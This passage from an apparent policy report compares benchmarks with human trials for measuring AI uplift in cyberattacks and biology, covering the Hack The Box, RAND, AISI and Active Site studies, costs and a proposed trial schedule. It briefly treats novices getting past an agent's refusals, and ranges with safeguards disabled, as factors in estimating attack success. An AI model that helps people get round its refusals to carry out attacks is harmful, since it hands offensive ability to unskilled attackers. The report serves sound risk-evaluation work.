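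A large hacking competition produced the opposite pattern. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. Among elite teams, those with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, while less skilled teams had weaker results. The comparison wasn't randomized, so the teams that used AI may have differed in other ways. But directing an agent is a different skill from asking a chatbot for help, and experts may be better at it.

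The Active Site and RAND trials both tested models that were soon out of date, and the Active Site trial also had low statistical power because so few people finished. In June 2026, RAND followed its trial with a study that compared AI agents with human performance on offensive cyber tasks. RAND concluded that the AI of April 2026 made these abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Both the models and the role of the human had changed since the trial, so comparing the two studies can't show how much of the difference came from each change.

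An agent's success rate can help predict what a novice could do. Suppose that an agent finishes an attack 60% of the time, and that half of novices could obtain it, set it up and get past its refusals. If those two rates are independent, about 30% of novices could carry out the attack without learning to hack. Tests in a cyber range can estimate the agent's success rate, but estimating the share of novices who could get it working requires a trial with people. AISI usually disables safeguards in its ranges, so its results omit an obstacle that RAND's participants faced.

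An agent's failure is less informative, because a skilled person might be able to get it past the one step it can't manage, and together they could complete an attack that neither could complete alone. Aguirre and colleagues recommend making studies of people working with AI a standard part of cyber assessments, and focusing on bottlenecks where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

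### Time and money

Once a component benchmark's question set is finished, evaluators can run it on a new model in hours, whereas end-to-end tests can take months to prepare or run. AISI needed five months to prepare Zero Energy, although GPT-6.2 Astra then typically solved it in less than a day. The RAND trial took about four months to run, and its results came out in late May 2026, roughly eight months after it began. If AI's cyber ability kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, it would have grown about 3.3-fold over those eight months.

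The costs are closer than these times suggest. METR gives figures for biology:

| Test | Cost |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark | About $0.4 million |
| Active Site laboratory trial | $1.9 million |
| LAB-Bench, a benchmark | $2.9 million |

Developers can reuse a benchmark, but METR points out that new models seem to beat most benchmarks within months. If a $0.4 million benchmark is useful for only six months, replacing it each time costs $0.8 million a year. The trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a 500-person trial, about the size needed to detect a doubling of Active Site's completion rate, would cost $6.2 million. The real figure would probably be lower, since most of the costs are fixed, according to METR. Adding another AI model to a trial is also fairly simple once researchers have recruited the participants.

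METR considers a lack of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than a lack of money. The Active Site trial took four people working full-time for more than a year to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval, recruit participants and run the study. Experienced teams could work faster, but some threats will need harder trials. For instance, teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new.

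Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. METR therefore proposes separating trials from individual releases. Researchers would run a large trial covering several models about every six months, and use the results to check whether benchmarks still predict what people can do. Developers would keep using the benchmarks for releases in between. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* makes the same recommendation ("RCT" means randomised controlled trial). It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since recent safeguards against biological misuse probably took months to build, according to METR.

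Under this schedule, a dangerous model could be in use for months before a trial reveals the problem. METR thinks that may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the model's safeguards. The proposal doesn't cover releases that a developer can't reverse, which would include open-weight models.
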